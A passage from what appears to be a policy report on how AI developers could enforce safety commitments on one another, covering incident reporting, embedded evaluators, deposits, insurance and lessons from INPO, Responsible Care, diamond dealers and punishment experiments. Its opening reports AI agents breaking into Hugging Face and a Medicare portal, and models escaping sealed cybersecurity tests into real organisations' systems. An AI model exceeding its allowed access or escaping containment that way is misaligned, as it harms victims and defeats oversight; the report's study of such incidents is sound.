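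Other incidents stayed hidden for longer. In June an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not receive a report of it until September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* counts the hacking of an Australian government website among a wave of admissions that followed the Hugging Face case. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how Anthropic's models got out of supposedly sealed-off cybersecurity tests and into real organisations' systems. Those tests dated back to April, and Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July.

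Checking each model just before its release would not have shortened the delay. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. A committee whose rules covered only released models would have had no right to investigate it.

### Would they have counted as breaches?

Neither the Hugging Face attack nor the Medicare access broke the White House Accord, because the companies did not sign it until 29 September. OpenAI had already signed the Seoul commitments, but an attack that nobody at the company ordered doesn't by itself show that OpenAI continued despite a risk above its own threshold. The committee would need evidence of what OpenAI knew about the risk beforehand.

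If the accord had been in force in July and the companies had promised controls that never fail, the break-in would have counted as a breach as soon as OpenAI traced it to its own agents. If they had promised controls of a good standard, the judges would have had to examine the controls and any earlier warnings.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has made a claim of the second kind. ITPro reports that the state has sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Bad luck could explain one incident much more easily than 80. But the count means little unless we know how many agents the company was running and how thoroughly it searched for problems, since a company that checks its logs carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't.

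The testable rule above would have made the judges' task easier, because they would not have had to decide what "robust" meant. OpenAI would have been in breach if it had let the model run code without making the 200 attempts, or if one of those attempts had reached an outside system.

The Medicare case is mainly about reporting. Suppose a rule had given a developer 72 hours to notify the victim after learning of an intrusion. The developer would have been in breach if it had known in June, but not if it had found out in September, so companies would have a reason not to look. Starting the 72 hours at the intrusion would punish companies for not reporting what they could not have known about. A better rule would require a weekly review of agents' logs and start the 72 hours on the day a proper review would have found the intrusion.

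### What embedded evaluators have been able to see

An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access, could shorten these delays by being there before anything goes wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators and called on governments to require the same of other developers. He wanted the evaluators to report incidents, help assess whether models and training processes are aligned, and verify that companies keep their safety commitments, which is the job of a committee's fact-finder. He wrote that they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

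OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access. On 18 September, in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations set out what they thought such promises should mean. They wanted several evaluators per company, with editorial control, protection from retaliation, and the same access as the company's highly privileged employees. They also said evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

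#### Access by December

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun work. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They did not get access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, has less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An evaluator on SecureBio's terms could not serve as a committee's fact-finder, because the accused company could suppress its findings.

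Redactions can remove important evidence from a published evaluation. Over about 11 weeks, METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. His statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), also describes this study as separate from the pledge on embedded evaluators.

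McCandlish's concern is reasonable, and it is awkward for a peer-enforcement committee because the judges would include rivals that could use the road map. The independent members could read the full evidence in confidence, while the developers on the committee received only the fact-finder's answers.

OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four assessors:

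- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the access as "scoped".
- METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce is to look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
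- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo speaks to, and that Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. These projects may reveal a good deal about how the models behave, but none gives an outsider a general power to check whether OpenAI is keeping its promises.

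#### Who pays, and who is too close

Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture in September and pays for its work directly. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and it told reporters that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Donations fund METR, which takes no payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In August METR announced that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months.

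Critics doubt that these evaluators are independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds that many of the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum share the same people and circle of donors. A former OpenAI policy adviser leads one of them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

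Accenture has the clearest conflict. It already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, the kind of commercial tie the open letter says evaluators should not have, and it could lose work over an unfavourable finding. Shared donors and former colleagues give METR a less direct reason to be lenient, and METR publicly said that Anthropic's August report had understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. Common backgrounds could still influence which risks the evaluators think to look for. Each company also chooses its own evaluators, so even an honest evaluator knows it may not be invited back.

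A committee could remove that last pressure by appointing the evaluators itself and paying them from a fund that every member pays into. One team could then evaluate several rivals. METR has already tried something similar. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. But a shared evaluator would hold several companies' secrets, so its own security would be important. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

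The contracts would have to change too. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. A committee could discourage such refusals by giving the company a week to confirm or deny the point and letting the judges count silence against it.

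## Choosing the sanctions

Even a well-proved breach does a company little harm if no sanction follows the verdict. A committee can choose from seven main sanctions, which differ in how much they hurt the offender, how much they burden the members that impose them, and whether the committee can reverse them if it later finds a mistake.

| Sanction | Cost to the offender | Cost to the other members | Can the committee undo it? |
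|---|---|---|---|
| Private censure | Embarrassment in front of peers | Very little | Yes, by withdrawing it |
| Publishing the finding | Lost customers, recruits and public trust, and perhaps lawsuits | Some harm to the whole industry's reputation | No, though it can publish a correction |
| Fine from a deposit paid in advance | The amount of the fine | Very little, since an outsider already holds the money | Yes, by refunding it with interest |
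| Loss of shared benefits | The price of buying or building a replacement | The offender's contribution to the shared arrangement | Partly, since late information may be useless |
| Dearer insurance | A higher premium until its rating improves | Very little | Yes, at the next renewal |
| Referral to a regulator | Anything from an inquiry to an order to stop work | Control over the case, and perhaps unwelcome attention to their own conduct | No |
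| Expulsion | Every benefit of membership | The offender's contributions and any hold over it | Only if the offender wants to come back |

Members have the least reason to leave the punishing to others when it is almost no burden to them, which favours censure, deposits and insurance. The last column matters because committees make mistakes, and they can refund a company's money but not restore its reputation. Under two of the voting rules compared earlier, a committee of five penalised an innocent company 22% of the time.

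### How the nuclear industry disciplines its members

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Every American utility with a reactor had reason to worry, because another accident at any plant might turn the public and the government against them all. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that inspects and grades its members' plants. Rees tells this history in *Hostages of Each Other*.

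The regulator is a separate federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can shut them down. The NRC checks that plants obey the law, and INPO holds them to a higher standard that the industry sets for itself, according to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), part of which INPO wrote. Since it began, INPO has included every organisation licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States. It has 22 members today, and their chief executives make up most of its board.

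In 2011, INPO was inspecting each of 66 sites every 24 months, and an inspection took five to six weeks, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. A team had about 20 people. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers who joined for that one visit and could not be employees of the utility under inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site watching people run and maintain the plant, and then wrote and argued over the report. INPO paid its own staff about as much as the industry did, so it could hire people who knew the work.

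INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and read out every grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, a slightly larger share got a 2, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or a 4. The chief executive responsible for a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the dinner that followed, in front of a larger audience, INPO named only the sites with a 1.

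A bad grade also brought help, because INPO followed the plant more closely and other utilities lent it experienced staff.

The grades also affected insurance costs. Nuclear utilities insure their plants against damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company owned by its policyholders. NEIL could see the grades and charged well-rated sites less. A utility that left INPO would have had to show NEIL that it had found equally good oversight elsewhere, and none had tried. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry this kind of insurance, so losing it would have put a utility's licence at risk. According to INPO, its evaluations still affect what members pay.

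#### Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known case began at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, records that in December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there and called the problems "longstanding". INPO scheduled more inspections, met the company's managers and wrote them increasingly worried letters, but got no satisfactory response. The regulator, the NRC, was no quicker to act. In 1985 one of its inspectors saw an operator dozing at the controls, but the NRC did not charge the company with a violation.

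In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. To restart it, Philadelphia Electric needed the NRC to accept a recovery plan. An industry panel convened by INPO found the plan seriously flawed, and INPO criticised the company's management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Other utilities concluded that INPO could end an executive's career.

The case also shows that private censure can fail for years. INPO had the facts 27 months before the shutdown, but its inspections, meetings and letters did not change the company's behaviour in that time. Its criticism became powerful once the plant was shut and the owner needed the regulator's permission to reopen it. A 27-month delay may be tolerable in an industry whose plants run for decades, but in the earlier example of AI developers with a 20% chance each quarter that their contest ends, the members had less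 than five months to respond.

### What INPO owed to the regulator and to its members' monopolies

Rees considers INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. But King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that he also credits its circumstances: INPO had few members, government regulation limited competition among them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By 2000, INPO had twice shown the NRC INPO's assessment of a plant, and the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

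The NRC was not an especially fierce regulator. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by the watchdog group POGO, collected complaints from inside the NRC in the 1980s, including one from an official who thought the agency had given in to industry pressure without needing to. This suggests that INPO relied more on the regulator's legal power to close a plant than on its zeal. INPO could supply expertise and persistence, but it could not have kept Peach Bottom shut by itself.

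The members' monopolies also made it easier for them to help and criticise one another. Most utilities in the 1980s sold power in their own territory at prices that state regulators approved. When Peach Bottom closed, the other chief executives did not gain its customers, and they stood to suffer if it had an accident. They could therefore lend the plant their best people, and their criticism of it was credible. AI companies compete for customers, so at a similar meeting most of those present would benefit from a rival's low grade, and some might leak it.

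INPO kept all its members even after some states opened their electricity markets to competition, so it could survive some competition. But power stations all sell the same product and have few secrets that would help a rival take their customers, so this is weak evidence of how a similar body would fare among AI developers.

INPO reports that at the end of 2024 the typical American plant was available to produce more than 93% of its maximum output, and that radiation doses and industrial accident rates were close to their lowest ever. The record shows that companies will submit to intrusive peer inspection for 45 years, but not how much of the improvement came from that inspection. The NRC's rules, the equipment and the operators' experience all improved over the same decades, and there is no group of American plants outside INPO to compare. INPO also acknowledges, in American Nuclear Society's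 *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, that it has had little communication with some newer reactor vendors, many of which work on very small reactors.

### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

The American chemical industry responded to a similar shock with a much gentler scheme. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people polled did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

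Members had to follow ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. A company had to have a programme for reducing its waste, for example, but it chose its own target. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. A board member of the association described the approach to a reporter as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the association's programme, but the association had never expelled one.

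King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, and covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of those companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in its part of the industry, and measured how fast each company improved from year to year.

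Companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same line of business, and after joining they improved more slowly than companies outside the programme. The slower improvement did not show up in a stricter test, which looked only at whether a company's own performance changed when it joined or left. But few companies joined or left during the period, so that test had little data. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it did not make members improve faster.

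The study also explains only a small part of the variation in companies' progress, and it did not measure whether the programme prevented accidents. Careful members may have reported their emissions more fully and so looked dirtier. Total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, and improvement across the industry sped up after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public pressure onto companies outside it.

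This pattern is to be expected if membership is valuable and nobody checks who deserves it. A company with a poor record has the most to gain from the respectability that membership brings, and once it has joined it feels less pressure to improve. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses these problems together with free-riding, since the whole industry suffers when self-regulation fails. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) had already identified collective action problems in Responsible Care when the programme was five years old.

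The industry later brought in outside checks. It responded to the research in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new compulsory security programme included third-party verification. King reports that a federal study credited his and Lenox's work with directly helping to improve Responsible Care, and he concludes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes need both impartial checks and a threat from government or campaigners. These changes addressed the weakness that he and Lenox had found. But certification that a company has the management system it claims does not establish that its plants pollute less, so the new rules are not themselves evidence of cleaner production.

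INPO and Responsible Care differ in too many ways for anyone to say which difference mattered most. Both relied heavily on embarrassing laggards in front of their peers. INPO's inspectors could establish who the laggards were, and a utility that ignored the inspectors faced higher insurance premiums and possibly the closure of its plant. Under Responsible Care, a chemical company graded itself and faced a penalty that the trade association had never used. AI companies' promises to the Biden White House were closer to Responsible Care, and the White House Accord improves on that model mainly by requiring an outside auditor.

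### Exclusion in the diamond trade

Exclusion can be a powerful penalty if members need one another to do business. In *Opting Out of the Legal System*, Bernstein (1992) studied how New York diamond dealers enforced their contracts without going to court. Dealers often sold on credit and sealed large deals with a handshake. A lawsuit could take three years, and a dealer waiting for his money might have to stop trading long before a judge ruled.

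The Diamond Dealers Club had 2,000 members, who handled about 80% of the rough diamonds that entered the United States. Each member had to agree to take disputes with other members to the club's arbitrators, who were also dealers and had to rule within ten days of a hearing. For simpler offences, a separate committee could fine a member up to $1,000 or keep him off the trading floor for up to 20 days.

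The club kept an arbitration secret if the loser paid promptly. If he had not paid within ten working days, it posted his picture and the decision in the club and informed the other diamond exchanges in a world federation of twenty. Each exchange had promised to enforce the others' judgments, so a dealer could not escape by moving his business to Antwerp or Tel Aviv. Bernstein describes a dealer's good name as a bond. It is worth the profit on the future trades he would lose by cheating, minus what he could earn by other means.

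The arbitrators suspended members more often than they expelled them. A suspended dealer has a reason to pay because he wants to return, whereas an expelled dealer has no membership left to lose and may sue the club for damaging his business or restraining trade. Expelled members could reapply after two years under the club's rules, but they seldom got back in that way. Bernstein found similar restraint in the American cotton trade, where some merchants refused to deal with an offender for a set period and then resumed cooperating.

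An AI committee could copy the preference for suspension and the speed, but the secrecy would be harder to copy. Dealers paid partly to keep disputes quiet. Publishing the fact-finder's findings before the vote, as suggested earlier, would remove that incentive but make the judges more honest.

The diamond trade also shows how exclusion can become a weaker sanction. Richman, in *Ethnic Networks, Extralegal Certainty, and Globalisation*, describes how lower-paid workers in India displaced Western merchants and how De Beers, the dominant supplier of rough stones, began selling directly to consumers. When businesses can trade outside the club, exclusion harms them less. A frontier developer that can raise its own money, build its own data centres and sell to its own customers is in roughly that position from the start.

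### Why an embargo needs a second threat

Medieval merchants faced a harder problem than the dealers, because they often had to discipline a ruler. A city could promise to protect foreign traders and then rob them or let others do so. Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast analysed this problem in a 1994 article on merchant guilds.

One merchant's threat to stay away means little to a city that receives hundreds. An embargo by all the merchants hurts the city, but it also tempts merchants to break it, because goods become scarce, prices rise, and the city can offer excellent terms to the first one who comes back. The embargo therefore holds only if the merchants can punish those who break it. According to the article, guilds gave them the organisation to do this.

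The Hansa, a league of mainly German trading towns, threatened to permanently exclude any member town or merchant that broke its 1358 embargo against Bruges. Bruges offered special privileges to Cologne, a member, but Cologne refused. Towns outside the league accepted similar offers, but the embargo still hurt Bruges enough that it came to terms in 1360.

A suspended AI developer would make the same kind of offer. It might pay a cloud provider above the market price or promise another developer a joint project. The agreement would need a penalty for accepting such offers, and members would have to be willing to impose it on a company whose only violation was keeping an old customer.

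### What AI developers could withhold from one another

Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange information about risks. A committee might add warnings about attacks on members' systems, results from shared safety tests and access to a common team of evaluators. It could easily withhold all of these from an offender, but withholding most of them would be a mistake. A developer that misses a warning is more likely to lose its model weights to a thief, who could then use them against anyone. Cutting an offender off from safety tests would make its next model more dangerous. INPO did the opposite with its worst plants, sending them extra inspectors and borrowed experts.

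It would be better to withhold benefits that have no effect on safety. The committee could suspend the offender's vote on future standards and its right to bring complaints, as the medieval judge does in Milgrom's model. It could also withdraw a certificate of good standing. That would hurt only if customers insisted on the certificate. Otherwise, the certificate would be worth little, like the badge that chemical companies awarded themselves. Suppose a developer has revenue of $60 billion a year, and 5% of it comes from governments, banks and hospitals that insist on the certificate. Losing the certificate would then put $3 billion a year at risk.

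### How large a deposit has to be

A deposit avoids the need to find something valuable to withhold. Each member pays money to an outside holder, such as a bank, and forfeits some or all of it if the committee finds that the member committed a breach. The deposit has to be large, since $100 million is about 15 hours' revenue for the developer that brings in $60 billion a year.

A rough minimum for the deposit is the profit from the breach divided by the chance that the company loses the deposit because of it. Suppose that releasing a model two months early raises the company's revenue by 10%, or $1 billion, over those two months, and that half of the extra revenue is profit. If the committee would catch and convict the company half the time, the deposit has to be at least $1 billion. If the early customers stay for a full year, the extra profit rises to $3 billion and the minimum deposit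 to $6 billion. If a better fact-finder raised the chance of conviction from 50% to 90%, the larger deposit would fall to about $3.3 billion.

Posting a deposit costs a company much less than losing it. If the company wants a return of 13% a year and the deposit earns 4%, it gives up about $90 million a year for each $1 billion deposited. Smaller members could deposit a share of their revenue, but a small company that is close to overtaking a rival may gain as much from cheating as a large one.

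A deposit's main attraction is that the holder can still hand it over after the contest ends. In the earlier example, with a one-year detection lag and a 20% chance each quarter that the contest ends, no exclusion costing 10 a quarter could deter a company that gained 20 a quarter by skipping tests. If conviction were certain, a deposit of about 64, slightly more than the company would gain in three quarters, would be enough. It would not deter a company that valued outright victory at far more than that.

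The agreement should send forfeited money to people outside the industry, perhaps to victims or independent safety research, so that no judge profits from a conviction. American courts may refuse to enforce a clause that fixes damages far above any reasonable estimate of the harm, and skipping a test may harm nobody. Bernstein's diamond dealers avoided this problem through arbitration. New York courts would set aside an award because of a faulty procedure, but not because they disagreed with its size. They could also intervene over apparent bias, and once took a case away from the diamond club for that reason. An AI committee made up of the accused company's rivals would invite the same challenge, so this is another reason to have an independent majority.

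### Whether cloud and chip suppliers could take part

Computing power is the one thing that nearly every developer needs continuously and many buy from someone else. A supplier could refuse to sell an offender more capacity but keep the existing service running, so the offender's customers would not lose a product they depend on. Even a few months without new chips might harm a developer more than any fine, and the committee could not undo that harm if it had convicted the wrong company.

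A supplier's refusal to provide computing would hurt Google much less than Anthropic, because Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, while Anthropic depends on Google and Nvidia. A committee whose strongest sanction applied only to some members would have trouble persuading those members to sign. Competitors that organise such a refusal may also break the law on boycotts.

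A supplier such as Nvidia will be more willing to withhold chips from an offender when chips are scarce, because it can sell them to someone else and lose almost nothing. When chips are plentiful, it loses the sale, and other sellers may take the order. But in a shortage the likely buyers would be the offender's rivals, which would then have a strong reason to vote for conviction. To prevent this, the agreement could direct the withheld chips to buyers outside the committee or bar the judges' companies from buying them.

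Suppliers could more easily agree in advance to sell only to companies that belong to the scheme or meet the same standards, much as NEIL normally insures only INPO members. Each supplier would then be applying its own published terms rather than joining an action against a particular customer. Suppliers would still need a reason to adopt those terms, and a company that earns billions from the fastest-growing developers may not see one.

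### The case for mutual insurance

In a mutual insurer, a member's carelessness costs the others money. Suppose six equal members share the first $10 billion of losses from a serious accident. If one of them causes a $10 billion loss, each of the other five pays about $1.7 billion. Members that would otherwise welcome a competitor's failure therefore have a financial reason to want it to fix its controls before an accident. This partly recreates the common interest that the nuclear utilities had.

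*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) examines when insurance makes companies more careful. Insurance can easily make them less careful, because a company that won't pay for its accidents has less reason to avoid them, a problem called moral hazard. An insurer can counter this by inspecting the company, charging more for bad practice, leaving part of each loss for the company to pay, or refusing cover. But insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business and settled for box-ticking. Trout thinks insurance could help most with catastrophes that could cost more than a developer owns, since a company has little reason to guard against losses it could never pay.

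His proposal is a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, that would cover a few major developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. He does not expect one to form without government help. It would need a law that required developers to buy the cover and barred each from meeting the requirement with an insurer it owned alone. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he states that it did not fund the research.)

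Mutual insurance would be hard for a voluntary committee to sustain because it needs a law to keep members in. Unlike a reactor owner, an AI developer could drop a policy it found too expensive. The companies most likely to cause an accident would be the keenest to join the mutual, and the most careful ones would be the first to leave once they saw that they were paying for the riskier companies' losses. Responsible Care attracted poor performers for much the same reason.

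A higher premium alone would also be a weak sanction. If a developer bought $10 billion of cover for $200 million a year, a 50% surcharge would cost it $100 million, or the same 15 hours of revenue. A fair surcharge would be hard to set, because there have been too few serious AI accidents to show how much a particular breach raises the risk. Six companies using similar methods might also all suffer from the same fault at once, which could exhaust the fund when every member needed it.

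Refusing cover would be a much stronger threat if lenders, large customers or a government required developers to have it. The mutual could then use the fact-finder's reports the way NEIL uses INPO's grades. It should be able to suspend cover for new models within days of a bad report, because a company that skips its tests in February will have released its model long before its policy comes up for renewal in December.

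## Keeping a sanction from starting a conflict

A developer that loses its insurance cover or its deposit may deny that it broke any rule, or accept the finding but argue that the penalty is far too large. It may be able to hurt the companies that voted against it. It may also decide to leave the agreement so that nobody can fine it again. A similar sequence of events led to war in England in 1215, after King John agreed to Magna Carta.

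Such quarrels can escalate because a company that thinks a ruling is unjust sees its response as self-defence, while its peers see it as a second offence. If each side retaliates with 1.5 times what it received, the fourth retaliation after a $100 million penalty exceeds $500 million.

The threat of retaliation can also deter members from joining a sanction, even if nobody carries it out. In the earlier example with a 20% chance each quarter that the contest ends, a member that lost 5 by joining needed a 14% chance of being decisive to make joining worthwhile. If there is also a one-in-four chance that the offender hits back and the member loses another 20, the expected loss from joining doubles to 10, and the member needs a chance of about 29%. The chance was only 15% when three of five members had to join and each was 80% reliable, so members that would have punished the offender now stay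 out.

### Experiments on punishment and revenge

Economists have studied these reactions by having students play for money. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) had groups of eight repeatedly draw on a shared resource that, like a fishery, yields less for everyone when people take too much. In some groups players could talk, in some they could pay to fine one another, and in some they could do both.

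Groups that could neither talk nor fine each other earned about 21% of the possible gain. Fines without discussion raised this to 37%, but only 9% was left after subtracting the fines and the cost of imposing them. Groups that talked once and chose to have fines earned 93%, or 90% after those costs. Groups that chose fines may have been more cooperative to begin with, which could explain part of the difference, but fines were of little use to groups that had not agreed on what they were for.

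Most later experiments follow the design in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999; journal version 2000). Each of four students receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a joint project. Each token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to every student, so the group gains 1.6 but the contributor gets back only 0.4. In some rounds, the students can see what each of the others contributed and pay to punish them. One punishment point costs one token and takes away 10% of the target's earnings for that round, and further points cost more.

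When the same four students stayed together for ten rounds, they contributed an average of 7.5 tokens without punishment and 17.0 with it. In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of them contributed everything, although nobody could gain by punishing then. When the groups changed every round, the average was 3.7 tokens without punishment and 11.5 with it. But students never learned who had punished them and could not retaliate. Six companies that know one another well could not count on that protection.

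Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, added a stage in which punished students learned how many punishment points each of the others had given them and could pay to punish those people in return. Among strangers, average contributions were 3.59 tokens without punishment and 3.77 with punishment and retaliation. In a control session where punished students could not retaliate, punishment raised contributions from 6.9 to 10.4 tokens.

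The students retaliated against a quarter of the 136 punishments. More than half of these replies matched the original punishment exactly, and only 13% were harsher, so the game produced little escalation. The main harm was that students became less willing to punish, for fear of retaliation. The published article, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), likewise finds that cooperators punished free-riders less and that groups earned less than groups without any punishment. A lack of open conflict on a committee may therefore mean that members are too afraid to bring a case.

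Revenge can also fall on people who did nothing wrong. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target. In Boston, average contributions were 9.3 tokens without the option to punish and 18 with it. In Athens, they were 6.4 and 5.7. Punishment made no significant difference to contributions in five of the 16 cities.

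In the less successful cities, students often punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Students punished in one round tended to do more of this in the next, which suggests that they were taking revenge on the people most likely to have punished them. This "antisocial" punishment was heavier in countries with a weak rule of law and in countries where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion and fare-dodging. But *Who punishes*, a later reanalysis of the data, found that contributing more did not bring a student more punishment in any city. In Riyadh and Muscat, it did not significantly reduce punishment either.

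#### When punishment helps

The largest test so far suggests that the setting matters more than the penalty. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested 360 combinations of 14 features of a public goods game, with 7,100 participants. In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what people had, but lowered a measure of the group's overall earnings from 0.71 to 0.63. Depending on the setting, punishment improved that measure by as much as 43% or reduced it by as much as 44%.

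In the games Alsobay and colleagues studied, whether participants could talk to one another was more than three times as useful as any other feature for predicting the result. Longer games made punishment more effective only if people could talk. The price of imposing a penalty and the size of the penalty barely improved the predictions, though Alsobay and colleagues warn that this could be a weakness of their statistical model. They asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict the results of new games, and none did as well as the model. A designer who feels sure that a sanction will improve matters should therefore rehearse it first with invented cases.

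Communication seems to help even when people can retaliate against those who punish them. In *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2016) had 192 students play 30 rounds in fixed groups, with punishment and revenge available in the middle ten. Some could attach a message to a punishment saying how much everyone should contribute and why. Others had to write to anyone they punished at the revenge stage. Either kind of message led to higher contributions and earnings than no messages, and combining them brought no further gain. This is a reason for a committee to send the offender a written explanation with every penalty and to require a written answer.

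### What student experiments can show about companies

Students in these experiments usually play alone for small sums, whereas a company decides through managers and lawyers who might calm each other down. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, tested part of this difference with 336 students, some of whom made every decision in teams of three after a minute's discussion. The teams retaliated about as severely as individuals did. They punished people who had penalised low contributors as severely as those who had penalised high contributors, and their chat logs show that they did so mainly out of anger. The option to punish did not significantly raise contributions among either teams or individuals.

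The experiments used groups of three students who could chat with each other and earned £13.86 on average, which is far from the situation of a company's board of directors. Differences in information and power matter more than the small sums. Every student knew exactly what the others had contributed, while companies may honestly disagree about whether a breach occurred. The students also had equal power, whereas one AI company may depend on another for rented computers.

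The students also had to pay to retaliate and got nothing back. Competitors, however, can profit from retaliating. A developer that hires away an accuser's best engineers hurts the accuser and gains the engineers. That could make companies retaliate more often than the students did, although a company that fears for its reputation might do so less. The experiments therefore can't be used to estimate how many AI developers would retaliate. They are better evidence that people who would otherwise punish hold back when the target can retaliate.

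### How the World Trade Organization limits retaliation

Governments can retaliate on a much larger scale than students can, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) has an elaborate procedure to contain retaliation. Under the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, a government could block a ruling against itself. Since 1995, a government with a complaint first has to ask for talks. If these fail, it can take the case to a panel, usually of three independent people. In an extreme version of the reversed voting rule, the panel's report becomes binding unless every member government, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

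The loser then gets time to comply, normally no more than 15 months. If it doesn't, and the two sides can't agree on compensation, the winner may ask permission to withdraw trade benefits from the loser, usually by raising tariffs. The retaliation may not exceed the harm the violation causes, and it has to end when the loser complies. If the two sides disagree about the amount, an arbitrator sets it. In return for this procedure, members promise not to judge violations for themselves or retaliate without permission.

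A dispute over meat labels shows how the procedure works. In 2008 the United States began to require shops to state which country beef and pork came from. American meat plants then had to keep imported animals apart from domestic ones, which was expensive, and many cut back on buying from Canada and Mexico. Both countries complained and won, first before a panel in 2011 and then on appeal in 2012, and the United States had until May 2013 to comply. It met the deadline with a new rule that required even more detailed labels. Another panel and then, in May 2015, the appeals body found that this rule also discriminated against imported animals.

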